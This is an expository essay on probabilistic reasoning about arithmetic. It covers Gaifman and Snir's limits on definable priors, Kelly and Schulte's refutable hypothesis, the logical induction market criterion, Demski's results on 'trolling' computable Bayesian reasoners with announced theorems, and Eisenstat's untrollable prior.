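- "For every x, φ(x)" has digit 1 exactly when φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all do.

Exactly one stream satisfies these clauses, so the sentence, which we call Table, is consistent. The last clause makes it a Π2 sentence by requiring every universal sentence with digit 0 to have some instance with digit 0.

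Gaifman and Snir prove that every definable prior gives Table probability 0. For any sentence σ of arithmetic, "Table holds and the digit for σ is 1" is equivalent to Table if σ is true and contradictory if σ is false. So if a definable prior gave Table a positive probability, it would give this combined sentence a positive probability exactly when σ is true, and that would define truth for arithmetic.

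The improbable law built by diagonalising against a prior depends on that prior, and another prior can learn it. By contrast, no definable prior, even one at level Δ100, can learn the hypothesis Table.

### Less dogmatic priors

Universal sentences about a stream of digits are easier. Gaifman and Snir construct a single Δ2 prior that gives every consistent sentence of this kind a positive probability. The prior also satisfies the Gaifman condition, so the probability of a true universal sentence tends to 1 as its instances accumulate.

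The prior is a mixture with one component for each consistent law. Take the law "there are never two 1s in a row". After a 1, its component gives the digit 0 probability 1, and otherwise it gives each digit probability 1/2, so its streams never break the law. For an arbitrary universal law, computing the component requires knowing which next digits leave some way of obeying the law forever. A digit does so exactly when, for every length, some continuation of that length breaks none of the instances it settles. Having such a continuation for every length guarantees an infinite stream that obeys the law, because each record has only two possible next digits. This condition is a universal statement, so a program that can look up whether universal statements are true can compute the prior.

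A computable prior cannot do the same, because it gives its own diagonal sequence probability 0. Still, Δ2 is one level lower than certainty about universal statements of arithmetic requires. Gaifman and Snir's scale does not count the uncomputability involved in knowing arithmetic, and a positive prior is enough here because data can then raise the probability toward 1.

In their words, "nondogmatism is bought at the price of higher complexity." However, some improvements don't require higher complexity. For any Δn prior, another Δn prior gives probability 1 to a law the first one rules out. Averaging the two gives a third Δn prior, which allows that law and everything the first prior allowed. So no Δn prior is the least dogmatic at its level.

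A single prior that allows everything allowed by at least one Δn prior has to come from the next level, Δ(n+1), where one prior can mix all the Δn priors. For n = 1, the difficulty is listing the computable priors, because some programs fail to produce a probability when asked. A program that can look up whether universal statements are true can find out whether a given calculation ever finishes. It follows each candidate until the candidate fails or breaks a law of probability, then fills in the remaining values so that the laws hold.

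Gaifman and Snir thought the more interesting trade-offs would be among computable priors. They asked whether a primitive recursive prior could give a positive probability to every primitive recursive law. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they begin.

A small change to the diagonal construction shows that no such prior exists. At step m, the new procedure estimates, to within 4⁻ᵐ, the probability of the record so far followed by 0 and the probability of the record followed by 1. It prints the digit with the lower estimate. The longer record's probability is at most 4⁻ᵐ more than half the old record's probability, so the probability tends to 0 as the record grows. The procedure needs only loops whose length is fixed before they start, so the law it generates is primitive recursive, and the prior gives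 that law probability 0.

### A law that a computer can refute but not predict

The results change if the instrument can print any whole number, not just 0 or 1. Table then has a universal version. The instrument prints 0 for each true sentence. It prints m + 1 for a false sentence of the form "for every x, φ(x)", where m is the smallest counterexample, and 1 for any other false sentence.

Printing the counterexample removes the "there is" from the last clause. If the entry for "for every x, φ(x)" is m + 1, one only has to check that the entries for φ(0), ..., φ(m − 1) are 0 and the entry for φ(m) is not. The whole description is now a universal sentence, and by the same argument every definable prior gives it probability 0. Gaifman and Snir's Δ2 prior for universal laws therefore has no counterpart for streams of numbers.

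In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) arrive at a similar hypothesis while asking a different question, whether a computer can test a theory whose predictions it cannot derive. They show that it can sometimes refute such a theory. Their hypothesis codes truth values and witnesses a little differently but works the same way. It predicts every entry, and no formula of arithmetic defines the predictions. Yet there is a program that eventually rejects the hypothesis if it is false and never rejects it if it is true.

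The program checks the entries against one another and against calculation. Suppose the instrument prints 0 for Goldbach's conjecture, but the conjecture is false and m is a counterexample. The program may not be able to detect the error yet. Later the instrument prints an entry for "m is the sum of two primes, if m is even and above 2". If this entry is 0, it contradicts calculation, and if it is not 0, it contradicts the entry for the conjecture. The program rejects the hypothesis in either case. For more complicated sentences, a wrong entry either breaks one of the clauses or implies a wrong entry for a simpler sentence, so the error eventually reaches a statement that the program can check.

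Kelly and Schulte prove that if a refutable hypothesis predicts a unique stream of digits, a program can compute the predictions. To find the n-th digit, the program runs the refuting program on all records of some length, then on all longer ones, until every record not yet rejected has the same n-th digit. The search must end because otherwise there would be an infinite stream with a different n-th digit that the refuting program never rejected. When any number can be an entry, the program cannot check every record of a given length because there are infinitely many.

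A definable Bayesian does worse than the refuting program on this hypothesis. Suppose the Bayesian's probability for the hypothesis tended to 1 when the hypothesis was true. Coherence requires that probability to drop to 0 as soon as the data contradict the hypothesis, even if no calculation has revealed the contradiction. The n-th entry the hypothesis predicts would then be the n-th entry in any sufficiently long record that left the probability above 0. This would define the hypothesis's predictions in arithmetic, which is impossible.

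Kelly and Schulte ask whether Bayesian methods are therefore an obstacle to finding the truth. They acknowledge that every Bayesian's prior assigns probability 1 to success, because it assigns probability 0 to the streams on which that Bayesian fails. They leave readers to decide whether a method should have to succeed on every stream or only with probability 1. They also ask whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like theirs, which would require an instrument that prints the truths of arithmetic.

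The refuting program succeeds because it is allowed to respond late. It can keep accepting a hypothesis that the data have already contradicted until later entries reveal the contradiction. A coherent Bayesian must reject such a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it, so the result does not apply to a reasoner whose probabilities may stay incoherent until further computation corrects them.

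## How do logical inductors treat universal statements?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities approaching 1 to longer and longer finite ranges of cases of a true universal statement, often well before anyone could check them. Its probability for the full statement approaches 1 only if the axioms prove it. For the consistency of PA, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

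*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines logical inductors to model someone who is still working out what the axioms imply. A logical inductor's probabilities may be incoherent on any given day and become coherent only in the limit.

### A market in sentences

Each sentence corresponds to a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, a program sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and it must buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Another program lists theorems of PA, adding more over time.

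A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It can use all prices so far, including that day's. It must write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot make it jump from buying to selling.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value in each plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to sentences in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

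Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader is never down by more than $4.50. From day 10 on, its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents while a share of B costs 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

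### Finding the prices

A program can compute prices that no trader exploits. The construction starts with a single trader's strategy for one day. Given any set of prices, an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, if it trades at all, so it cannot profit in any world.

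The program searches through fractional prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's gains over all days therefore total at most $1.

To handle all traders at once, the program merges them into one. It makes a copy of the k-th trader for every whole-number budget b, shrinks the copy's orders whenever it might lose more than b dollars, and then multiplies the orders by 2^(−k−b). These scaled copies can lose at most $2 in total, so if any trader had bounded losses and unlimited gains, the merged trader would too. But the program sets prices so that the merged trader gains less than $1, which means no trader can have both.

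### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of the main theorems all describe a trader that would exploit the prices if the theorem were false.

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are coherent over PA, because a trader could exploit any incoherence. If a theorem had a limiting price of 90 cents, a trader could wait for it to appear on the list and then buy a share every day. If PA proved that A and B are not both true, but the limiting price of "A or B" differed from the sum of the limiting prices of A and B, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

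Theorems also reach high prices before anyone proves them. If a program can write out the n-th theorem in a sequence in a number of steps polynomial in n, then the price of that theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long its proof. Otherwise a trader could buy one share whenever this price was below, say, 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. The trader would never have more than $1 at stake, and it could wait even 10¹⁰⁰ days for a proof.

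These are guarantees about the long run. No program can compute a day by which a given theorem's price will be close to 1. One can even set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence will still be a logical inductor.

The most important guarantee for universal statements is *non-dogmatism*. If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, then P∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of φ tended to 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. Since PA does not refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth would have no upper limit. PA doesn't have to settle φ, because the definition counts gains in any plausible world. Selling shares in the same way stops the price from tending to 1.

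Among sentences that PA does not refute, simpler ones have a higher guaranteed minimum price in the limit. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print φ. For some constant C above 0, every φ that PA does not refute has a limiting price of at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)), and every φ that PA does not prove has a limiting price of at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). The idea behind the proof is to split a $1 fund among buyers of all sentences, giving more to buyers of simple ones.

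### The consistency of PA

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, then for each n the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" is a theorem, because a finite search confirms it. The sentence is also quick to write, because it contains the program for f instead of the number f(n). A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 1, even if f(n) is a tower of n tens and no one could carry out the search.

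The same goes for theories stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, the price on day n of "ZF has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1, even though PA cannot prove that ZF is consistent.

A rule that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would do just as well on these sentences. It would do worse on inconsistent theories, because it would classify each one as consistent until it found the contradiction. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the n-th theory is consistent" tends to 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find. The same is true of any sequence of false universal statements that a program can quickly write out, because PA refutes each of them.

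If PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, then it neither proves nor refutes "PA is consistent", so by non-dogmatism the limiting price of that sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. For a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and any computable function f, the day-n price of "the search succeeds within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows, while the price of "the search succeeds at some point" converges to a positive number.

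The 2020 forum post *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?* asks whether logical inductors obey the convergence rule. Its example is people who become more confident of the Collatz conjecture as computers check more starting numbers.

Checking instances of a universal statement does not change its limiting probability, because P∞ is coherent and so already gives every true instance probability 1. If P∞ gives "PA is consistent" probability 0.7, conditioning on any number of instances leaves it at 0.7. Likewise, verifying that a number's Collatz path reaches 1 does not change the limiting probability of the Collatz conjecture, since PA proves that result too.

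### Could a trader bet on the ordinary numbers only?

In a comment on the 2020 post, Steven Byrnes asked why no trader could specialise in ordinary numbers and ignore nonstandard ones. Such a trader would pay 70 cents for a share of "PA is consistent", since the statement is true of the ordinary numbers.

A trader that buys "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" eventually sees that sentence proved, collects $1 and can bet again. But a trader that buys "PA is consistent" never has its bet settled, because no theorem of PA settles the sentence, and worlds in which it is false remain plausible every day. If this trader buys one share a day at 70 cents, it is $7 down in those worlds after ten days and $700 down after a thousand. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the prices. If it stops after spending $70, it has 100 shares and can gain at most $30.

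The trader also cannot restrict its bets to the ordinary numbers, because it can only buy and sell sentences, and no formula in PA's language separates the ordinary numbers from the nonstandard ones.

One could change the definition of exploitation to ignore worlds in which some true universal statement fails. The trader would then gain 30 cents a day without risk, so unexploitable prices would have to tend to 1 on every true universal statement. The prices would still have to be coherent in the limit, but no computable sequence of prices can meet both requirements.

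Experience with settled statements can still affect the price of an unsettled one. In the construction above, a trader's profits increase the amount it can afford to lose. So a trader that profited from betting on well-tested conjectures that were later proved can bet more on "PA is consistent". Benson-Tilsen makes a related point in the discussion of Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). If mathematicians have an efficient procedure for judging statements before they can prove them, a trader can use it too, which forces prices to be at least as accurate as the procedure's judgments.

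Traders profit from accuracy only on statements that a proof or calculation eventually settles. Even a very rich buyer cannot push the price of "PA is consistent" to $1. At 99.9 cents, a seller loses a tenth of a cent per share if PA is consistent and gains 99.9 cents if it is not. A seller with $1 to lose can therefore sell a thousand shares.

### The next case and all cases

Checking instances matters when the axioms don't settle them. For example, we can add a new symbol B to PA's language, with no axioms about where it holds, and read B(n) as "the n-th digit that an instrument prints is 1". Let Fₙ be the statement that B holds for every number from 0 to n.

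A stronger form of non-dogmatism applies to whole lists of sentences. If a program can print the list and its sentences are jointly consistent with PA, then all their limiting prices are at least some fixed ε > 0. The proof again uses a trader that buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, each time choosing a sentence on the list whose price is low enough. Every share pays out in a world where the whole list is true.

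The list F₀, F₁, F₂, ... is consistent with PA. Its limiting prices never increase with n, because each statement implies the one before, and they never fall below ε. They therefore approach some number L above 0. After n + 1 ones, the probability that the next digit is also 1 is

P∞(Fₙ₊₁)/P∞(Fₙ),

which tends to L/L = 1. So the reasoner becomes practically certain of the next case.

Now consider another list, whose n-th sentence is "Fₙ holds, but B fails somewhere". This list is also jointly consistent with PA, because B could hold of every ordinary number and fail at a nonstandard one. So the limiting prices on this list are all at least some δ above 0. Since Fₙ is true either because B holds everywhere or because it fails somewhere later,

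P∞(all given Fₙ) ≤ 1 − δ/P∞(Fₙ),

which tends to 1 − δ/L. The probability of "every digit is 1" rises as the ones accumulate, but its limit is below 1.

For example, suppose P∞(Fₙ) tends to 0.4 and P∞(all) is 0.3. The probability that the next digit is 1 tends to 1, while the probability of "all" rises from 0.3 towards 0.75. The remaining 0.25 belongs to worlds in which the first exception comes after every ordinary number, so no digit the instrument prints can count against them.

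Computability alone does not force this result. P∞ is Δ2, but so is the prior that Gaifman and Snir constructed for streams of digits, which satisfies the convergence rule for universal laws. The difference is that Gaifman and Snir allow only the ordinary numbers, whereas a logical inductor must leave some probability for every theory consistent with its axioms that a program can list.

P∞ assigns any finite record of digits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff and Levin's predictor assigns it, so P∞ also learns to predict the next digit of every computable pattern.

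### Sentences about their own price

For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, χₙ is true and its price should have been high; otherwise, χₙ is false and its price should have been low.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and collect $1, because χₙ would be true and calculating that day's price would prove it. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling. Near 80 cents, a trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling, which the continuity requirement rules out.

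Garrabrant had earlier proposed the 50-cent version as a test for such algorithms. He thought his own Benford learner would very likely fail it, because it searched for patterns rather than maximising its accuracy.

The reference to a particular day makes χₙ manageable. Once day n has passed, a finite calculation settles the sentence, and its price moves to 0 or 1. A universal statement about all later days is harder. For each k, let Vₖ be equivalent to

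"on every day after day k, the price of Vₖ is below one cent".

Infinitely many of these statements are true. Suppose instead that Vₖ is false for every k from some point on. PA refutes each false universal statement, and a program can write these statements quickly, so for every large enough k, the price of Vₖ is below one cent on day k. Another of the paper's theorems ensures that the price stays below one cent on every later day. That makes Vₖ true, which contradicts the assumption.

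Each true Vₖ therefore has a price below one cent on every day after day k, even though each day's price confirms another instance of it. A trader who realises this can buy shares for less than a cent each, but they will never pay out, because Vₖ is not a theorem. Non-dogmatism guarantees only that the price does not tend to 0.

### What inductive coherence left open

Before logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed a weaker criterion in *Inductive Coherence*. It applies to a program that produces an estimate for each sentence at each stage n, and has three conditions:

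- The estimate for a contradiction tends to 0.
- If a program can quickly write out a sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next, the estimate for the n-th sentence at stage n converges.
- If a program can quickly write out three sequences, and PA proves for each n that exactly one of the three n-th sentences is true, their estimates at stage n have a sum that tends to 1.

These conditions are enough to make the limit coherent. They also imply the earlier result that estimates for quickly written theorems tend to 1 in time, which we can show by using the theorems as one sequence in the third condition and repeating a contradiction for the other two.

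But the conditions barely constrain the price of a universal statement that PA leaves undecided. The prices of a logical inductor for PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" satisfy all three conditions for PA, because this theory proves everything PA proves. Yet the price of "PA is consistent" tends to 0. If the added axiom is instead "PA is consistent", the price tends to 1. Neither sequence of prices is a logical inductor for PA itself, because non-dogmatism rules out both limits.

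### Is a limit below 1 a defect?

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logic, and show that their prices have the first twelve. The thirteenth, "Gaifman inductivity", is the convergence rule for universal statements. They explain that their prices lack it because no computable process can combine it with coherence in the limit.

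This explanation is incomplete. The impossibility result implies only that a coherent, approximable probability must be below 1 on *some* true universal statements, whereas non-dogmatism keeps a logical inductor below 1 on *every* true universal statement that PA does not prove. Even an uncomputable reasoner could not both be non-dogmatic and assign probability 1 to every true universal statement, because "PA is consistent" is true but unprovable in PA.

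Whether this is reasonable depends on what the price is meant to measure. According to Yuan, a coherent probability over PA expresses uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. On this reading, a limit of 0.7 for the consistency of PA is not a mistake, because the reasoner has only the axioms and their consequences, which hold both in the ordinary numbers and in models where PA seems inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues seem comfortable with this, and joke that their algorithm, when asked whether PA is consistent, starts "waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers".

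But someone who asks whether PA is consistent usually wants to know whether a person could in principle write down a proof of a contradiction in PA, and nonstandard "proofs" are irrelevant to that question. A probability of 0.999 might pass for sensible caution, but the criterion does not require the limit to be nearly that high. The price of a true Vₖ stays below one cent forever, which is hard to describe as caution because it amounts to near-certainty that a true statement is false.

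The harm is limited because these errors never affect a bet that a finite calculation could settle in the trader's favour. Anyone who needs to know whether a contradiction appears within f(n) steps gets the right answer in time. But the errors matter to someone choosing which axioms to trust, since that choice depends on the whole universal statement.

Someone who accepts that PA is consistent can condition the prices on "PA is consistent". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this produces a logical inductor for PA plus that axiom, so the price of "PA is consistent" tends to 1. Conditioning on "PA is inconsistent" likewise produces a logical inductor for PA plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. The prices are not guaranteed to favour the true one, so the choice between the two axioms has to rest on other grounds, such as the thought that PA's axioms are plainly true of the ordinary numbers.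 Even after someone adds the true axiom, the price of the enlarged theory's consistency tends to a limit below 1.

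## Can true theorems push a computable believer's probabilities up and down?

Someone who announces only theorems of PA can push a computable Bayesian's probability for an undecided sentence close to 0, then close to 1, then back again, as often as they like. Checked instances of a universal statement never lower its probability, so they cannot do this, but other theorems can.

A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, but a logical inductor does not learn by conditioning. The Bayesian considered here does, replacing P(A) with P(A given T) when it learns a theorem T. Since no computable P is coherent over PA, this P respects only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", which a truth table can check. For example, it gives "B or not B" probability 1, but it may give a theorem of PA probability 1/2 until it learns that theorem. We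 also assume that P gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, so it never has to condition on a sentence with probability 0.

### Two kinds of announcement

Let A be a sentence that PA leaves undecided, and let B be a theorem. Then "A implies B" and "A or B" are also theorems, because both follow from B. They move the odds of A, P(A)/P(not A), in opposite directions.

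- "A implies B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, so it multiplies the odds of A by P(B given A).
- "A or B" rules out only the case where A and B are both false, so it divides the odds of A by P(B given not A).

Suppose A has even odds and P(B given A) is 1/2. Announcing "A implies B" removes half of A's probability, leaving 1/4 for A against 1/2 for not-A. The odds of A are now 1 to 2, so its probability is 1/3. Ten such announcements, each using a new theorem whose probability given A is 1/2 just before the announcement, bring the odds to 1 to 1,024. Ten more announcements of the form "A or B", each using a new theorem whose probability given not-A is 1/2 just before the announcement, make the odds even again.

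A confirmed instance is an announcement of the second kind. Let A be "for every x, φ(x)", and suppose the reasoner already knows that A implies φ(n). Then "φ(n)" and "A or φ(n)" are equivalent for the reasoner, so learning φ(n) can only raise the probability of A or leave it unchanged. But "A implies φ(n)" is an announcement of the first kind. A reasoner who knows only propositional logic has to learn it at some point, which can lower the probability of A.

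In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski compares the downward push to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may trust the axiom less, because it has a consequence they find hard to believe.

The announcer's theorems give no such reason to doubt A. PA proves B whether or not A is true, and the reasoner lowers the probability of A only because it does not yet know B. If the announcer then announces B, the two announcements together have the same effect as B alone, which multiplies the odds of A by P(B given A)/P(B given not A). When both conditional probabilities are 1/2, the odds of A return to their value before the two announcements. The announcer has an advantage because there are always further theorems it can withhold.

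### Why a suitable theorem always exists

Each push needs a new theorem, since a reasoner who has learned "A implies B" gives B probability 1 given A. New theorems are always available, because no program can separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes. Such a program would have to answer yes to every theorem, no to every refutable sentence, and either yes or no to every undecided sentence.

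Suppose W were such a program. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence Z that PA proves equivalent to "W outputs no on Z". W's run on Z is finite, so PA can verify its result. If W outputs no, PA proves Z, so W has output no on a theorem. If W outputs yes, PA refutes Z, so W has output yes on a refutable sentence. In either case, W does not separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

The argument goes back to Stephen Kleene. Kirst and Peters (2023) describe his work on it as far less well known than the usual route from the halting problem. Aaronson (2011) gives a version without any logic in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Suppose a program always halts and correctly predicts the result of any program that eventually accepts or rejects, but may give either answer for programs that run forever. One could then write a second program that obtains the prediction about itself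 and does the opposite.

The Gödel–Rosser theorem follows from inseparability. If PA were consistent and decided every sentence, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by searching for a proof or refutation of each sentence. Salehi (2012), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon*, calls the theorem equivalent to the existence of two sets that programs can list but not separate. Cheng (2022), in *Effective Inseparability and Some Applications in Meta-Mathematics*, describes a stronger property of PA. If one program's list includes every theorem, another's includes every refutable sentence, and the lists don't overlap, a third program can use the first two to compute a sentence on neither list.

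Some theorem B of PA has P(B given A) below 0.52. Suppose instead that P(B given A) were at least 0.52 for every theorem B. The negation of a refutable sentence C is a theorem, so P(C given A) would be at most 0.48. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by estimating each probability to within 0.01 and answering yes if the estimate is above 1/2 and no otherwise, but no program can do this. With finer estimates, the same argument works for any threshold above 1/2. The announcer can find such a theorem by going through the theorems of PA and computing P(B given A) for each. Replacing A with its negation gives a theorem that pushes the probability of A up.

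After each announcement, the reasoner's new probabilities are still computable. They are also still positive for every sentence X that PA does not refute, because when T is a theorem, PA does not refute "T and X" either. The announcer can therefore repeat the procedure forever, pushing A's probability below 1/10, above 9/10, below 1/100, above 99/100 and so on. This proof applies to any computable P that respects propositional logic. Demski gives Scott Garrabrant most of the credit for it.

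Between pushes, the announcer can read from a complete list of theorems. The reasoner then eventually learns every theorem, but the probability of A still never settles.

The probability of a provable sentence settles once the announcer announces that sentence. Until then, about twenty downward pushes can lower it from even odds to one in a million. So the problem affects conjectures that mathematicians will eventually prove, as well as those they can't.

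A reasoner with an uncomputable P that was coherent over PA would be immune, because it would already be certain of every theorem.

### Predicting the announcer does not help

In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that the announcer can drive the probability of A to 0 by going through all the theorems B₁, B₂, B₃, ... and announcing "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on, without choosing the theorems carefully. He sketches this for a reasoner who learns that sentences are provable, but the argument is simpler for one who learns the theorems themselves.

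After n announcements, the odds of A are the original odds times

P(B₁ and B₂ and ... and Bₙ, given A).

This probability never rises as n grows. Suppose it approached a limit L above 0. For some n it would be below 1.1 × L. Given A and the first n theorems, the reasoner would then assign every theorem a probability above 0.9, because the theorem's joint probability with them can't be less than L. Every refutable sentence would have probability below 0.1. A program could compute these probabilities and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do that, so the limit is 0.

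As long as P is computable and respects propositional logic, the product would still tend to 0 even if the list came from a very simple program that the reasoner knew exactly. This would hold even if the reasoner's prior gave extra weight to the sentences the announcer is about to produce.

A reasoner with enough computing power can protect itself by proving the theorems before the announcer reaches them, so that the announcements change nothing. But the reasoner's own theorem prover also produces theorems in some order, and nothing guarantees that this order is harmless. Demski is more worried about this risk than about a hostile announcer. The announcer represents a badly ordered search that a reasoner might run on its own.

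### Learning that a theorem is provable

A reasoner that hears a theorem announced learns both the theorem and the fact that a proof of it exists. Demski hoped that conditioning on "B is provable" instead of B might prevent the oscillation.

He required P to give probability 1 to some basic laws about provability in PA, including "if B is provable, then B" for each sentence B. PA does not prove all instances of this law, but a program can still follow it, because GLS, the logic that combines these laws, is decidable.

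The announcer now targets the claim that A is *irrefutable*, meaning that PA has no proof of not-A. The announcement is "PA proves that A implies B", where B is again a theorem. If A is refutable, PA proves "A implies B" whatever B is, so the announcement takes nothing away from that possibility. It therefore multiplies the odds that A is irrefutable by

q(B) = P(PA proves "A implies B", given that A is irrefutable).

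If A is irrefutable, PA cannot prove both "A implies B" and "A implies not B", so q(B) + q(not B) is at most 1. If q were at least 0.52 for every theorem, it would be at most 0.48 for every refutable sentence, and a program that estimated q could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. So some theorem B has q(B) close to or below 1/2, and announcing that PA proves "A implies B" cuts the odds roughly in half or by more.

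Demski's proof uses the probability that B is irrefutable where the proof here uses q(B), and one of its inequalities is reversed. Demski's proof assumes that B and not-B cannot both be likely to be irrefutable, but a reasoner who thinks B is undecided will consider both likely to be irrefutable. The theorem still holds because the proof with q(B) does not need that step.

Both proofs use self-reference at the same step. The sentence Z is equivalent to the statement that a separating program rejects Z, and that program now works by estimating q. This step does not need the formula for "provable".

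Pushing down the probability that A is irrefutable also pushes down P(A), because P(A) cannot exceed that probability. This follows from the law "if not-A is provable, then not-A", which implies that if A is true, it is irrefutable. Applying the same method to not-A pushes P(A) up.

If the reasoner is already certain that PA does not refute A, the announcer cannot use the downward method, and if the reasoner is certain that PA does not prove A, the announcer cannot use the upward method. But Demski shows that if the reasoner eventually became certain, for every sentence, either that PA does not prove it or that PA does not refute it, a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by watching for whichever certainty came first. This assumes the program can recognise a probability of exactly 0. Since no program can make that separation, there is some undecided sentence on which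 the announcer can keep using both methods.

Demski had wanted a reasoner's later beliefs to match its earlier conditional probabilities, so that it would never regret learning a theorem or wish to change how it learns. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he doubts that this goal requires conditioning. A reasoner can defer to its future self by giving A probability 0.7 on the assumption that its future self will, even if it cannot predict how that self will respond to a particular proof. This allows non-Bayesian methods of learning.

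### Eisenstat's prior

Another way to avoid the problem keeps Bayesian updating but changes the evidence. Suppose a visitor sees ten red balls from a pit of coloured balls. The evidence this gives about the pit depends on whether someone drew the balls at random or picked out red ones. The reasoner in Demski's theorems conditions on a theorem without considering how it came to hear that theorem. Sam Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, includes a simple model of how theorems are announced.

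Let μ be a computable probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive weight. Suppose we draw sentences from μ one after another, discarding any that propositional logic alone shows to contradict those already kept. The prior probability of a sentence A is the chance that A appears somewhere in the resulting infinite sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ….

When the first announcement is B, the reasoner conditions on "φ₁ = B", and it conditions on later announcements in the same way. After n announcements, the probability of A is the chance that A appears if the random drawing continues from those n sentences.

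**The bounds.** If PA leaves A undecided, no set of theorems contradicts A or its negation. So however many theorems the reasoner has heard, the next draw may still be A, with a chance of at least μ(A), or not-A, with a chance of at least μ(not A). Discarding other sentences can only increase these chances. Once either sentence appears, the other never can. Therefore

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A)

after every announcement. If both weights are 1/100, nobody can push A below 0.01 or above 0.99 by announcing theorems.

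"A implies B" still counts against A, because drawing not-B would now exclude A. But the sentences that could exclude A have a total weight of at most 1 − μ(A), which limits how far such announcements can lower A's probability. Suppose A and not-A each have weight 1/100, and the announcer announces "A implies B" for ten different theorems B, where each theorem and each negation has weight 1/1,000. If no other sentences mattered, the probability of A would fall from 1/2 to a little over 1/3. Under the earlier form of updating, ten theorems that each have probability 1/2 given A would lower it to 1/1,025.

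Eisenstat's prior is consistent with Demski's theorem because its bounds depend on conditioning on B's position in the sequence as well as its appearance. If the reasoner used the same prior but conditioned only on B appearing *somewhere* in the sequence, the theorem would apply and the announcer could again push A's probability up and down forever.

A program can compute this prior's probabilities to any required accuracy. At each step, at least one of A and not-A is consistent with the earlier draws. If each has weight 1/100, the chance that neither has appeared after 1,000 draws is below 1 in 20,000. The program can therefore calculate how many draws it has to consider, and it can check each for propositional consistency in a finite number of steps. Demski's earlier random-theory process can't be computed this way because it required consistency with PA, which no program can decide.

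The bounds alone would allow A's probability to move between 0.01 and 0.99 forever. To show that it converges, let m be the smaller of μ(A) and μ(not A), and let ε be a small number, such as 1/1,000. We can choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and not-A and is large enough that the sentences outside it have total weight below ε × m. At each step, drawing A or not-A is then more than 1/ε times as likely as drawing a sentence from outside the set. So with probability above 1 − ε, A or not-A is drawn before any sentence outside the set.

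The announcements can affect draws within the set only by ruling out combinations of truth values for its sentences. There are finitely many combinations, and none returns once ruled out, so after some announcement no more are ruled out. From then on, only draws outside the set can change the probability of A, so it moves by at most 2ε. Since this holds for every ε, the probability converges.

The limit depends on which sentences the announcer eventually announces, not on their order. If these are exactly the theorems of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent over PA. They match those of Demski's random-theory process, modified to draw single sentences from μ instead of using the outputs of random programs.

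### What the bounds leave open

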